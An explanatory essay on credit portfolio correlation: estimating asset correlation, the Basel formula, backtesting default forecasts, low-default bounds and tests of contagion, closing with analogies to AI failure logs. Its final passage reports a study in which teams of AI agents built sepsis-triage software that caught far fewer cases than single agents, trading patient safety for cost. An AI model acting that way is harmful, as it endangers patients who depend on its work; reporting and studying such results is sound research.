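Frei and Wunsch simulated 80 quarters with a true ρ of 5%, in which the state of the economy had a correlation of 0.7 with the previous quarter. The method of moments gave an average estimate of about 4.4%, which is 11.5% too low. Maximum likelihood was 9.2% too low when it treated the quarters as unrelated and 6.8% too low when it was given the correct pattern of correlation between them. They then derived a correction from the correlation between quarters seen in the data, which reduced the shortfall to 2.2%. The corrected estimates were more scattered, and their typical error was slightly larger, about 1.7 percentage points compared with 1.5. The correction is still worth using, mainly because estimates that are low on average make reserves too small on average. For a $1 billion portfolio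 with a true ρ of 10%, the loss that should be exceeded once in a thousand years was $20.0 million. The uncorrected method put it at $18.4 million and the corrected one at $19.9 million.

Longer records do not help if the model assumes the wrong distribution. In *The robustness of estimators in structural credit loss distributions*, Batiz-Zuk, Christodoulakis and Poon found large biases at every sample size when the borrower's own part, U, did not follow a normal distribution. Newer methods relax some of the other assumptions. In *Estimating correlation parameters in credit portfolio models*, Jakob gives maximum likelihood methods that allow for small portfolios, few defaults and PDs that differ between borrowers and change over time. In *Parameter estimation, bias correction and uncertainty quantification*, Pfeuffer, Nagl and colleagues supply free software that reduces the bias and reports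 how uncertain the estimate is, so that a bank can add a margin for that uncertainty.

### Why do share prices give higher numbers?

Defaults are rare and banks count them only once a year, so banks can instead estimate asset correlation from share prices, which change every day. In Merton's model, shareholders own whatever is left after the debts are paid, so a company's share price depends on the value of its assets. The simplest method uses the average correlation between the share returns of pairs of companies as the asset correlation. A more careful method first calculates each company's asset value from its share price and debt. It uses an option-pricing formula, because a share resembles an option to buy the assets by paying off the debt.

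In the simulations of Düllmann and colleagues, estimates from two years of weekly prices for 50 companies had a typical error of 1.5 percentage points when the true ρ was 10%, compared with 2.2 points for estimates from forty years of default records for 5,000 borrowers. The prices did better because two years of weekly data contain 104 draws of the common factor.

With real data, default records usually give lower correlations than asset values do. *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model* (Frye, 2008) reproduces a comparison of fourteen studies. The ten that used default records mostly found correlations below 10%, for example 3.4% to 6.4% and 5.7%. The four that used asset values mostly found correlations above 10%, for example 11.25% and 21% to 24%. Frye's own estimate, from 826 defaults among American companies between 1983 and 2003, was 5.4%, with a 95% confidence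 interval from 2.9% to 10.8%.

Düllmann and colleagues tested whether the bias of short default records explains the difference, and concluded that it may explain a large part but not all of it. Judging by their figures, it seems to explain rather little for records of twenty years or more. If the true ρ were 10%, estimates from twenty years of defaults would average between 9.2% and 10.0% at a PD of 1.2%, well above 5.4%. Estimates also vary by chance, with a typical error of 3 points, so an estimate of 5.4% would not be very surprising if the true ρ were 10%, but would be very surprising if it were 25%. Default records can therefore be reconciled with the lower estimates from asset values but hardly with the higher ones. For records of five or ten years, the bias is a better explanation, especially if the true correlation is high.

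Frye argues that the rest of the gap is real, because companies don't default exactly when the model predicts. Some default while their assets still exceed their debts, for instance because they run out of cash. Others are insolvent but survive because a bank lends them more. Frye proves that if such exceptions occur at random, joint defaults are rarer than the asset correlation implies. Changes in the value of companies' debts also make joint defaults rarer if they are independent, but debts that move together could cancel or reverse this effect.

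The asset correlation may also fall as a company gets into trouble, because its fate then depends more on its own lenders, unions and customers than on the economy. Frye tested this with monthly asset values inferred by the credit analysis firm Moody's KMV. The correlation between a company that later defaulted and other companies stayed fairly constant until about five months before the default, and then declined. This evidence is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a guess about how lenders behave, although the asset values come from the model that Frye criticises.

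The estimated correlation also depends on how default is defined. Düllmann and Scheule first counted German companies as defaulting only when they became legally insolvent, which often happens late. When they scaled the default rates to the money that banks had set aside for bad loans, the rates rose and became more volatile, and the estimated correlation for large firms in the weakest class rose from 4.5% to 9.4%. A low estimate can therefore partly reflect a narrow or late definition of failure.

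The simulations that favour share prices could not settle this dispute, because simulated companies default exactly when their assets fall short. Düllmann and colleagues did try one departure from the simple model, letting the asset correlation drift over time. With a true average correlation of 10%, this raised the typical error of the price method from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. That was still better than ten years of default records (5.0 points for a PD of 1.2%) but worse than forty years (2.9 points). For predicting joint defaults, share prices give a more precise estimate than a default record does, but of a related quantity rather than the right one.

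The estimated correlation, ρ, affects which loans a bank prefers. Frye compares an $80 million loan to a company with a 0.1% probability of default and a $2 million loan to one with a 10% probability, assuming that a defaulting company repays nothing. With ρ = 5.4%, each loan would lose about $0.6 million in a once-in-a-thousand-years downturn. With ρ = 24%, the larger loan would lose about $2.8 million and the smaller one about $1.2 million. A bank that overestimates the correlation will therefore find loans to safe companies unattractive and lend more to weak ones.

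Errors matter even more for collateralized debt obligations, securities that pool many bonds or loans and pay their investors in order of seniority. The most senior investors lose money only if very many of the pooled loans default together. Heitfield (2008) showed in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations* that small errors in parameters such as ρ can greatly change the estimated risk of these senior claims, and that the available data are too limited to estimate the parameters precisely. By then, rating agencies had downgraded many highly rated securities of this kind.

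### A correlation fixed by rule

Under the Basel rules, banks with their supervisor's permission estimate each borrower's PD themselves. They may not estimate the correlation. For companies, the rules compute it from the PD:

ρ = 12% × w + 24% × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

The denominator of w is very close to 1, so the correlation is approximately 12% + 12% × e^(−50 × PD). It is close to 24% for the safest borrowers and 12% for the riskiest. At a PD of 0.1% it is 23.4%, at 1% it is 19.3% and at 5% it is 13.0%. The rules subtract up to 4 percentage points for companies with annual sales below €50 million, and the full 4 points for those with sales of €5 million or less. The version in force since 2022, set out in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to regulated financial institutions with at least $100 billion in assets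 and to unregulated financial institutions of any size. The correlation is fixed at 15% for home mortgages and 4% for credit cards and similar revolving loans.

The bank then sets Y at −3.09, the worst value in a thousand years, and calculates the default rate, which is 14.0% for a PD of 1% and ρ = 19.3%. Capital has to cover the part above the expected 1%, multiplied by the share of each loan the bank would lose, with a further adjustment for long loans. With Frye's 5.4% in place of 19.3%, the default rate would be 4.9% and the capital less than a third as large. Frye cautions against a direct comparison, since the regulatory number is meant to give a suitable amount of capital as well as describe default rates.

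The Basel Committee says that it derived the corporate correlations from default records kept by supervisors in the G10, a group of large industrial countries. It found that correlation falls as PD rises and increases with company size, though it says the evidence on size is not conclusive. Düllmann and Scheule also found that correlation increases with size, but among medium and large German firms they found that it rises with PD, the opposite of the Basel pattern. For retail loans, the Committee worked backwards from supervisors' loss records and large banks' own estimates of the capital they needed, choosing correlations that would reproduce that capital on average.

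The Basel Committee prescribes the correlation partly because it required the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, whatever else the bank has lent, so that the rules could work for many kinds of banks and countries. The Federal Reserve economist Michael Gordy proved that essentially only models with a single common factor and very many small loans have this property. The Committee judged that measuring how each loan fits into each bank's portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. The Committee's *Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) also lists competitive equality across countries among its aims, and two banks that lend to the same company would not compete on equal terms if each used its own correlation.

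The difficulty of estimating ρ is another reason not to let banks choose it themselves. The ten invented years of default rates were compatible with any ρ from about 5% to 28%. For a PD of 1%, those two values give default rates of 4.8% and 21% in the worst year in a thousand, and capital requirements that differ by a factor of about five. A bank could defend almost any value in between, and supervisors could not easily prove it wrong, because tests of risk forecasts are also weak when defaults are correlated. The Committee notes that banks have an incentive to hold as little capital as they can. It set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates and in the model. Banks whose loans are less diversified than the formula assumes have to address the difference separately, and if they don't, their supervisor is supposed to step in.

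## How do banks test a risk model when defaults are correlated?

The Basel rules require banks to run regular backtests, which compare forecast and observed default rates for each *rating grade*, a group of borrowers to whom the bank assigns the same probability of default (PD). Correlation makes the results harder to interpret, because a PD that is too low and a bad year for the whole economy both produce more defaults than the bank forecast.

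### The binomial test

The most common backtest treats defaults as independent. Suppose a bank assigns a probability of default (PD) of 5% to a grade of 200 borrowers, so it expects 10 defaults a year. If the PD is correct and the borrowers default independently, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 3.1, and it will be 15 or fewer in roughly 95 years out of 100. A supervisor who works at 95% confidence therefore accepts the PD if 15 or fewer borrowers (7.5%) default, and otherwise concludes that it is too low. About one correct PD in twenty is rejected by chance. Supervisors test only for PDs that are too low, because those leave a bank with too little capital.

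With an asset correlation of 5%, the default correlation in this grade is only about 1.2%, but the design effect for 200 borrowers is 3.4 and the standard deviation rises to 5.7 defaults. Twenty defaults (10% of borrowers) are then within the normal range, and a supervisor who keeps the threshold at 7.5% will reject many sound forecasts. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 1% and 19 defaults. If defaults are independent, the probability of 19 or more is 0.7%, so the supervisor can reject the forecast with 99% confidence. With an asset correlation of 5%, the probability is 11.1%, which is too high to reject the forecast.

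A test that assumes independent defaults produces more false rejections as the number of borrowers grows. In a large grade of n borrowers, the threshold is about PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n), which moves towards the PD as n grows, but the default rate still varies with the common factor. With a PD of 5% and 10,000 borrowers, the threshold is only 5.4%. If the asset correlation is 5%, the default rate exceeds that threshold in more than a third of years, and the share of false rejections approaches 43% as n grows further.

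### A correction for borrowers and years

In April 2026, staff of the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, published a corrected test in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the binomial distribution with the one-factor model and makes each year's common factor a fraction ψ of the previous year's plus a new random draw, so bad years tend to follow bad years. The threshold is again set so that, if the PD is correct, the default rate exceeds it 5% of the time. For the grade of 200 borrowers with a PD of 5%, the threshold rises from 7.5% under independence to 10% with an asset correlation of 5%, and to 13.5% if ψ is also 80%. With an asset correlation of 10% and the same ψ, it is 17%, more than twice the threshold under independence.

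They then simulated each combination of settings a million times with correct PDs and counted how often each test rejected them. The table gives the results for a PD of 5%, an asset correlation of 5% and a ψ of 80%. A test that works as intended would reject the correct PD in 5% of simulations.

| Borrowers | Binomial test | Corrected for borrowers only | Corrected for borrowers and years |
|---|---|---|---|
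| 500 | 25.0% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 28.6% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 33.5% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 34.6% | 11.9% | 4.9% |

For a default probability of 0.5%, the binomial test did somewhat better, with false rejection rates of 12.9% to 25.4%, because binomial noise matters more when few defaults are expected.

Casellina and colleagues applied the tests to loans that 45 EU banks made to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. Of 2,250 observations, each covering one rating grade in one year, the binomial test rejected 301, which made up 16.7% of total exposure (the money at risk). With a ψ of 80%, the corrected test rejected 3.5% of exposure at an asset correlation of 5% and 2.9% at 10%. If the banks had raised each failing PD just enough to pass, their combined Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) would have fallen by 0.103 percentage points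 under the binomial test and by 0.038 under the corrected test with a 5% correlation.

The banks' average PD was about 1.5 times the default rate over the period, so even the higher figure does not suggest that they were generally careless. But in the lowest tenth of banks the PD was only about half the default rate, and one bank's cautious forecast does not protect the depositors of another whose forecasts are too low.

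### A wrong correlation can excuse a bad model

The correction's weakness is that the tester has to supply the correlation. The test works in the simulations because it uses the same correlation that generated the defaults. Nobody knows that value for real loans, and Casellina and colleagues say eight years of data are too few to estimate it. They took 5% to 10% from the literature for the asset correlation and 80% for ψ, although the link between years in their own data was about 40%. They chose the higher value to show a range between two extremes.

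The correlation a test assumes can decide whether a bank's forecast passes. In one grade in the data, the bank had 9,493 borrowers and forecast a probability of default (PD) of 1.54%, but 166 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 1.75%. The binomial test, which assumes independent defaults, rejected this PD, which covered about €29 billion of loans. A PD just 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed, so the test seems too strict. But with an assumed asset correlation of 5%, the same grade would pass with up to about 313 defaults, a rate of about 3.3% and more than twice what the bank forecast.

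Suppose a bank forecasts a probability of default (PD) of 1% for a grade of 10,000 borrowers, and the true asset correlation is 5%. The one-factor formula gives the approximate chance that one year's test rejects the forecast in two cases: when the forecast is right, and when the true PD is 2%.

| Asset correlation assumed in the test | Threshold | Rejected if the true PD is 1% | Rejected if the true PD is 2% |
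|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 30% | 76% |
| 5% (correct) | 2.2% | 5% | 34% |
| 12.8% | 3.1% | 1% | 14% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 8% |

Even with the right correlation, in two years out of three the test fails to detect a probability of default that is half as high as it should be. If the supervisor assumes a correlation of 20%, the test fails to detect it eleven times out of twelve, and the bank can cite the result in its defence.

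The table includes 12.8% because the EBA staff's settings are equivalent to that asset correlation. Their new random draw has a variance of 1 every year, so carrying over part of the previous year's factor raises the factor's total variance to 1 / (1 − ψ²), or 2.8 when ψ is 80%. A larger variance affects a single year's threshold in the same way as a higher asset correlation. With a ψ of 80%, an asset correlation of 5% gives the same threshold as a 12.8% correlation with no link between years, and a 10% correlation becomes equivalent to 23.6%. Other researchers shrink the new draw to keep the variance at 1, so the link does not change their one-year threshold. Casellina and colleagues say they chose their version to make the distribution's tail heavier, and do not claim it is more realistic. Still, the figure of about 3% depends on correlations more than twice those they quote from the literature.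 Judging by their results for other settings, asset correlations of 5% to 10% alone would leave roughly 4% to 6% of exposures failing.

The 3% rejection rate is also hard to interpret because it is lower than expected. A test at 95% confidence rejects about 5% of PDs that are exactly right, but the corrected test rejected only 64 to 83 of the 2,250 observations, or 2.8% to 3.7%. Banks add a safety margin to their PDs, which could explain the low rate, but the assumed correlation could also be too high. The eight years of records are consistent with both explanations.

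Casellina and colleagues also tried a test that uses all eight years together. It compares the second-highest annual default rate with what the one-factor model allows, so that one exceptional year cannot decide the result. For a PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 5%, the second-highest rate should stay below 2.27%. The test rejected grades holding 16.1% of exposures, about the same share as the binomial test over the whole period. Some of the excess rejections are probably false, since the test ignores the link between years, and in simulations with a ψ of 40% it rejected about 11% of correct PDs. But it can also find grades whose default rate is repeatedly, though only moderately, too high, which a one-year test with a wide threshold will keep passing. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the safer reading is that the true share of bad PDs is between 3% and 17%.

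### How supervisors live with this

Supervisors knew about the difficulty before the current rules took effect. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), also known as Working Paper 14, contains research by supervisors from eleven countries but is not official guidance. The supervisors calculated how many defaults it takes to reject a PD of 1% at 99% confidence in a grade of 10,000 borrowers. The threshold is 125 if defaults are independent, 322 if the asset correlation is 5%, and 755 if it is 20%. They suggested using the binomial test as an early warning, so that a failure would lead the supervisor to look more closely at the bank's rating system but would carry no immediate penalty.

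Another test, the *normal test*, does not need an assumed correlation between borrowers. It averages the yearly gaps between the default rate and the forecast, then compares that average with how much the gaps vary from year to year. That variation already reflects the correlation. The test does assume that the years are independent, and it has only one observation per year.

The normal test, a common check on forecast probabilities of default (PDs), is weak when defaults are correlated. In one simulation, 1,000 borrowers had PDs half a percentage point higher than the bank's forecasts, which ranged from 1% to 6% over five years. At 95% confidence, the test missed the error 37% of the time when defaults were independent, and 86% of the time with asset correlations of 5% to 9% and a mild link between years. In the correlated case, a "traffic light" test, which gives each year a colour from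 green to red and counts the colours, missed the error 76% of the time, but it also rejected about 11% of correct forecasts when it should have rejected 5%. The Basel Committee's validation group concluded that no really powerful test of PDs existed and that, because of correlation, developing one seemed impossible.

A bank can also forecast the PD for the coming year from current economic data, such as unemployment, so that the forecast already includes much of the common factor. Defaults may then be close to conditionally independent given those data, as Tasche's 2006 chapter points out, and the binomial test becomes reasonable again. This works only as far as the economic data capture the common factor, and it doesn't help with the PDs that EU banks report for capital purposes, which are meant to be long-run averages.

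Supervisors can also *benchmark* a bank's PDs by comparing them with other banks' PDs for the same borrowers, or by comparing the bank's grades with a rating agency's. This needs no defaults, so the shortage of bad years doesn't matter. But it has its own problems, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's working paper describes. Banks use different scales and sometimes different definitions of default, and a rating agency's grades for large companies may suit small firms badly. A bank whose PDs differ from the others' may simply have used another method. And if all the banks estimated their PDs from the same run of good years, they could agree closely and all be too low.

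Publishing a range is the most candid option because, unlike a single percentage, it lets readers see how much the result depends on the correlation. Casellina and colleagues propose a regular dashboard that gives the binomial result as an upper limit beside the result corrected for correlation. For 2024, the upper limit was 12.1% of exposures and the corrected result was zero. But a supervisor can't tell from a range this wide which banks to challenge.

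### Portfolios with no defaults

For some loans, such as those to governments or large banks, there may be no defaults to test against. The observed default rate is then zero, but the true probability of default is almost certainly higher. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) gives a way to estimate how high that probability could be before a record of no defaults becomes implausible.

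If n borrowers default independently with probability p, the chance that none of them defaults is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A grade of 300 borrowers without a default therefore has an upper bound of 0.99%. Pluto and Tasche's example also has a better grade of 400 borrowers, none of whom defaulted. If the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly, the better grade is no riskier than the weaker one. The most cautious assumption is that the two are equally risky, so the bank can pool all 700 borrowers, which gives the better grade an upper bound of 0.43%.

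When defaults are correlated, the chance of seeing none is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over all values of the common factor, where θ is the PD in a year with that value. There is no simple formula for p, but a computer can calculate it numerically. Pluto and Tasche used an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest value in the Basel formula for companies.

| Confidence | 300 borrowers, independent | 300 borrowers, correlated | 700 borrowers, independent | 700 borrowers, correlated |
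|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.37% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 1.89% | 0.33% | 0.96% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| 99% | 1.52% | 5.30% | 0.66% | 2.92% |
| 99.9% | 2.28% | 9.84% | 0.98% | 5.77% |

At 95% confidence, correlation roughly triples the upper bound on the probability of default (PD), and at 99.9% it multiplies the bound by four to six. The bound rises because a year without defaults may just have been a good year. If the PD is 2.78% and defaults are independent, a group of 300 borrowers will have a year without defaults about once in 4,700 years. With an asset correlation of 12%, this happens once in 20 years.

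Correlation between defaults raises the upper bound on the probability of default. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) gives an example with one default among 1,000 borrowers. The bound at 90% confidence is 0.39% if defaults are independent, 1.94% if the asset correlation is 18%, and 2.91% if it is 24%. Going from 125 borrowers to 2,000, still with one default, divides the bound by 16 if defaults are independent but only by about 6 if the correlation is 24%.

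A longer record helps far more. If the 300 borrowers go five years without a default, Pluto and Tasche's 95% bound falls from 2.78% to 0.37%, because five good years are much less likely than one. This assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the common factors of neighbouring years. They chose 0.3 because they felt that years far apart should be almost unrelated, and they call the choice of such values partly a matter of taste. Tasche later removed another arbitrary choice, the confidence level, by assuming that every PD between 0% and 100% is equally likely at first, then averaging over the values that remain plausible after seeing the data. But his estimate for one default among 1,000 borrowers still rises from 0.2% under independence to 1.7% or 2.7% under the two correlations he used, and he says there is no convincing reason to prefer those correlations.

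A supervisor who assumes that defaults are independent can mistake an ordinary bad year in a backtest for proof of a bad model. In a portfolio without defaults, the same assumption leads a bank to treat an ordinary good year as proof of safe borrowers, and a developer whose AI model has passed every test can make the same mistake. A supervisor who wants to avoid missing a bad model should assume a low correlation in the backtest and a high one when calculating an upper bound on the default rate from a record with no defaults. A bank that wants to hold as little capital as possible would choose the reverse, because a high correlation makes excess defaults easier to attribute to bad luck and a low one reduces the upper bound.

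## When failures cluster, is the cause shared or spreading?

Preventing the next cluster of defaults requires knowing why defaults are correlated, whereas a backtest needs only the size of the correlation. *Correlation in Corporate Defaults* (Duffie, 2008) lists three possible causes: risk factors that lenders can observe, risk factors that they can't, and contagion. A rise in interest rates is an observed factor, and bad accounting can be an unobserved one. When Enron and WorldCom collapsed, investors learned of practices that other companies might also have used, so those companies looked riskier even though the collapses hadn't harmed them. *Essays on Correlation Modelling* (Nielsen, 2011) gives an example of contagion. In June 1970 the bankrupt Penn Central railway stopped paying smaller railways for the use of their cars, while they still had to pay Penn Central. The Lehigh Valley Railroad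 went bankrupt three days later.

If failures spread, isolating the first borrower or AI instance to fail can save the rest. Isolation does nothing about a shared cause, which someone has to remove or hold reserves against.

### The same counts from different causes

Suppose 1,000 AI instances each do one task a day, one after another, and the next instance fails with probability (0.19 + k) / (19 + n), where n instances have already finished and k of them failed. The first instance fails with probability 0.19/19, or 1%. The second fails with probability 5.95% if the first failed and 0.95% if it didn't. This is contagion, since each failure makes later ones more likely and nothing else connects the instances.

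Now suppose instead that the instances have no effect on each other but share one failure probability θ, drawn each morning from a beta distribution that has a mean of 1% and gives a failure correlation of 0.05. This process and the contagious one, which statisticians call Pólya's urn, give exactly the same probability to every possible sequence of successes and failures. An operator who recorded only the outcomes, even in order, could not tell the two processes apart, no matter how many days of data they collected.

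The operator could tell whether failures spread by cutting contact between instances. If failures had been spreading, every instance would then fail independently with probability 1%, and the standard deviation of the daily count would drop from 22.5 to 3.1. If the cause were shared, the standard deviation would stay at 22.5. Without such an experiment, the operator has to measure the shared circumstance and check whether it explains the clusters. Economists can't experiment on companies, so they have had to rely on measurement.

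### Resetting the clock

Most bank models assume that defaults are independent given some observed factors. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 2,770 American non-financial companies between 1979 and 2004, of which 495 defaulted.

They began with a *default intensity* for every company in every month. This is the predicted number of defaults per year for a company in that condition, so an intensity of 0.01 means about a 1% chance of default within a year. The predictors were the company's distance to default (how many standard deviations its assets lie above its debts), its share return over the past year, the three-month US Treasury rate and the past year's return on the S&P 500 share index.

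The intensities of all surviving companies are then added up, and the running total serves as a clock that advances one unit each time the expected number of defaults rises by one. With 1,500 companies at an average intensity of 0.5% a year, a calendar year lasts 7.5 units, and at 4% it lasts 60. A year of recession therefore lasts longer on this clock than a year of boom, and if the predictors explain all the clustering, defaults arrive at a steady average pace.

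If companies default independently given their intensities, the chance that none defaults during a period is e^(−z), where z is the total intensity accumulated over the period. Since z is also the time that has passed on the new clock, the chance of waiting longer than z for the next default is e^(−z), whatever the state of the economy and however many companies have just failed. Events with this property form a *Poisson process* with rate one. Cutting the new time into bins of c units gives independent counts whose mean and variance both equal c. A variance well above c means that some clustering remains.

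| Predicted defaults per bin | Number of bins | Average defaults | Variance expected | Variance observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.20 | 4.04 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.25 | 6.04 | 10.37 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.33 | 8.04 | 14.93 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.39 | 10.03 | 20.07 |

To judge whether the excess could be chance, Das and colleagues squared the gap between each count and c, divided by c and added up the results. For bins of 10, the sum was 91. If the assumption held, the sum would be about 45, and one as large as 91 would occur about once in 10,000 times. They rejected the assumption at every bin size. The excess also grew with bin size, as it would if a missing factor changed slowly and its effect built up over time. For bins of 4 or more, high counts tended to follow high counts.

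Still, the predictors explained most of the clustering. In another test, which looks for too many short gaps between defaults, the data were 11.5 standard deviations from independence in calendar time and 3.5 on the new clock. Das and colleagues could reproduce the remaining clustering by adding a correlation of 1% to 4% between the companies' hidden credit quality. The rating agency Fitch estimated the total correlation at about 14% for companies in different sectors and 20% for companies in the same sector.

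### Other predictors, another verdict

Das and colleagues said they had jointly tested whether the intensities were right and whether defaults were independent given the intensities. Adding the growth of industrial production helped predict defaults, but the tests still rejected the joint hypothesis.

Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, tested the assumption with different predictors on an almost identical set of defaults. The extended version in Nielsen's thesis covers 2,557 industrial companies and 370 defaults from 1982 to 2005. Lando and Nielsen replaced the Treasury rate with the gap between ten-year and one-year rates. They also added industrial production and, from each company's accounts, its size, share of short-term debt and *quick ratio* (cash and money owed to the company, relative to bills due soon). They ran nine tests at six bin sizes. With the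 predictors of Das and colleagues, they rejected the assumption at the 5% level in 30 of the 54 results. With the new predictors, they rejected it in only one, fewer than chance would usually produce.

A model with more predictors can fit chance patterns in its data, and Lando and Nielsen, like Das and colleagues, tested their intensities on the same defaults they had used to estimate them. A second reply, *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* (Kramer and Löffler, 2010), is useful because it estimated default rates out of sample. It made some other changes and also found no reason to reject conditional independence.

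Passing the test does not rule out contagion. Lando and Nielsen simulated 2,000 companies for 24 years, half with a good rating and a default intensity of 0.1%, half with a poor rating and an intensity of 1%. Whenever a poorly rated company defaulted, 1% of the well-rated companies immediately lost their good rating. The simulated defaults passed every test despite this built-in contagion. Each downgrade raises the predicted number of defaults, which makes the clock run faster, so the defaults that follow are no more clustered than the test expects. The test can't detect contagion that works through a predictor, here the rating, because it takes the predictor as given.

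They therefore looked for effects of defaults on the predictors. They found none on quick ratios and a weak one on distance to default: an average year's 15 defaults raised the typical company's default intensity by about 3.7%, when the average intensity was only 0.6% a year. Downgrades by the rating agency Moody's became more frequent after defaults, though this may only mean that Moody's examines all companies more closely after a failure.

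They also fitted a model in which each default directly raises the default intensity of all other companies by an amount that then fades. This effect added nothing when the predictors included each company's own condition, but it was significant at the 1% level when they used only economy-wide predictors. Whether the same defaults look contagious can therefore depend on the choice of predictors.

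### A hidden factor or contagion?

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, assumed that some predictors will always be missing and represented their effect with a hidden factor, which statisticians call *frailty*. The factor multiplies every company's default intensity, drifts over time and tends to return to its average. If more companies default than the observed predictors imply, the estimate of the factor goes up, and so does the predicted risk of every other company.

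A study of 2,793 companies, with 496 defaults, estimated that a hidden factor made default rates about three times as high in 2001 as in 1995, beyond what the observed predictors explained. The study then forecast how many of the 1,813 companies active in January 1998 would default within five years, using only what was known at that date. The forecast's 95th percentile was 216 defaults and its 99th was 265. The actual number was 195, which is high but within the forecast. A model without the hidden factor would have given a negligible probability to a number that high.

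Part of the extra risk comes from future changes in the factor, and part from not knowing its level on the day of the forecast. In one example the two parts were about equal. An operator releasing a new AI model faces the same two kinds of uncertainty.

However, Schwenkler's 2021 slides, *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty*, describe the hidden factor as originally a statistical artefact that absorbs whatever correlation the observed factors leave unexplained. It can absorb the effects of contagion too. Duffie and colleagues said their framework could not handle cases where one company's default harms another, such as the 2005 bankruptcy of the car-parts maker Delphi, which threatened General Motors.

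Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, allowed for observed factors, hidden factors and contagion. They rejected the hypothesis that American corporate defaults cluster only because of observed and hidden factors, found strong evidence that contagion is a significant source, and found no significant clustering beyond these three causes. This is a better comparison than the earlier ones because it includes a hidden factor as an alternative explanation to contagion. Nielsen had criticised Azizpour and Giesecke's 2008 estimate of contagion for leaving out company-level predictors and for including 24 simultaneous railway defaults, 22 of them by Penn Central companies. Lando and Nielsen counted defaults within one corporate family in the same month as a single event.

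The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. If a default lowers other companies' share prices, later defaults will look like an effect of those prices in a model that includes them as predictors, and like contagion in a model that doesn't. A test of conditional independence therefore also tests the choice of predictors. If the test rejects independence, either a predictor is missing or failures spread. If it doesn't, failures may still spread through the predictors.

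### Rescaling the log of an AI system

The method carries over to AI almost unchanged. An operator would replace distance to default with facts about each request, such as task type, context length and the tools the instance needs, and replace interest rates with circumstances that many instances share, such as the version, the system prompt and the server load. A statistical model turns these into a failure probability for each request, and the running sum of the probabilities is the clock. If the model predicts 2 failures an hour at night and 20 at midday, ten units of new time last five hours at night and half an hour at midday.

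With 2,000 recorded failures, the operator could form 200 bins of ten. If the variance of the counts exceeded the mean by more than about 17%, the operator could reject conditional independence with 95% confidence. A busy service can collect 2,000 trivial errors in a day, while the economists needed 25 years of data to get 495 defaults. Serious failures are much rarer, and five would be too few for the test.

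The choice of predictors matters as much here as it does for companies. Suppose an operator had used the length of the queue for remote workers to predict robotaxi stalls during the San Francisco power cut. The stalls might have looked independent even though the waiting cars were delaying each other. Without queue length as a predictor, the test might have rejected independence. To find this kind of contagion, an operator has to check whether earlier failures change the predictors, as Lando and Nielsen did.

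The most important missing data are records of requests that went well. Das and colleagues had 392,404 monthly observations of companies, nearly all from months when the company did not default. Published accounts of AI incidents describe failures and seldom give comparable details for the successes, so outsiders can't calculate an intensity. AI errors are also harder to date than bankruptcies. A customer may discover a wrong refund weeks later, and a news story about one error can prompt others to report theirs, which would make the reports cluster even if the errors hadn't.

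The operator has to record which instances were in contact and decide what counts as one failure. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) starts fifty copies of itself and all of them repeat its mistake, counting fifty failures has the same problem as counting the 22 Penn Central railways separately.

### Agents that affect each other

Unlike economists, AI operators can run the same agents with and without contact, or with and without a shared input. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the shared input. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In one condition all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and in the other the nine numbers differed. Both conditions used the same instructions and the same numbers overall, and only the grouping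 changed. With two models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly. Here the shared input alone changed the joint result, and records of individual choices would have shown almost no sign of the change.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers, running the same model. The single agent and the team each had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up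 about 30 times.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The second task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A failure rate measured on single agents is therefore a poor guide to how often teams fail, and the gap on one task does not predict the gap on another.

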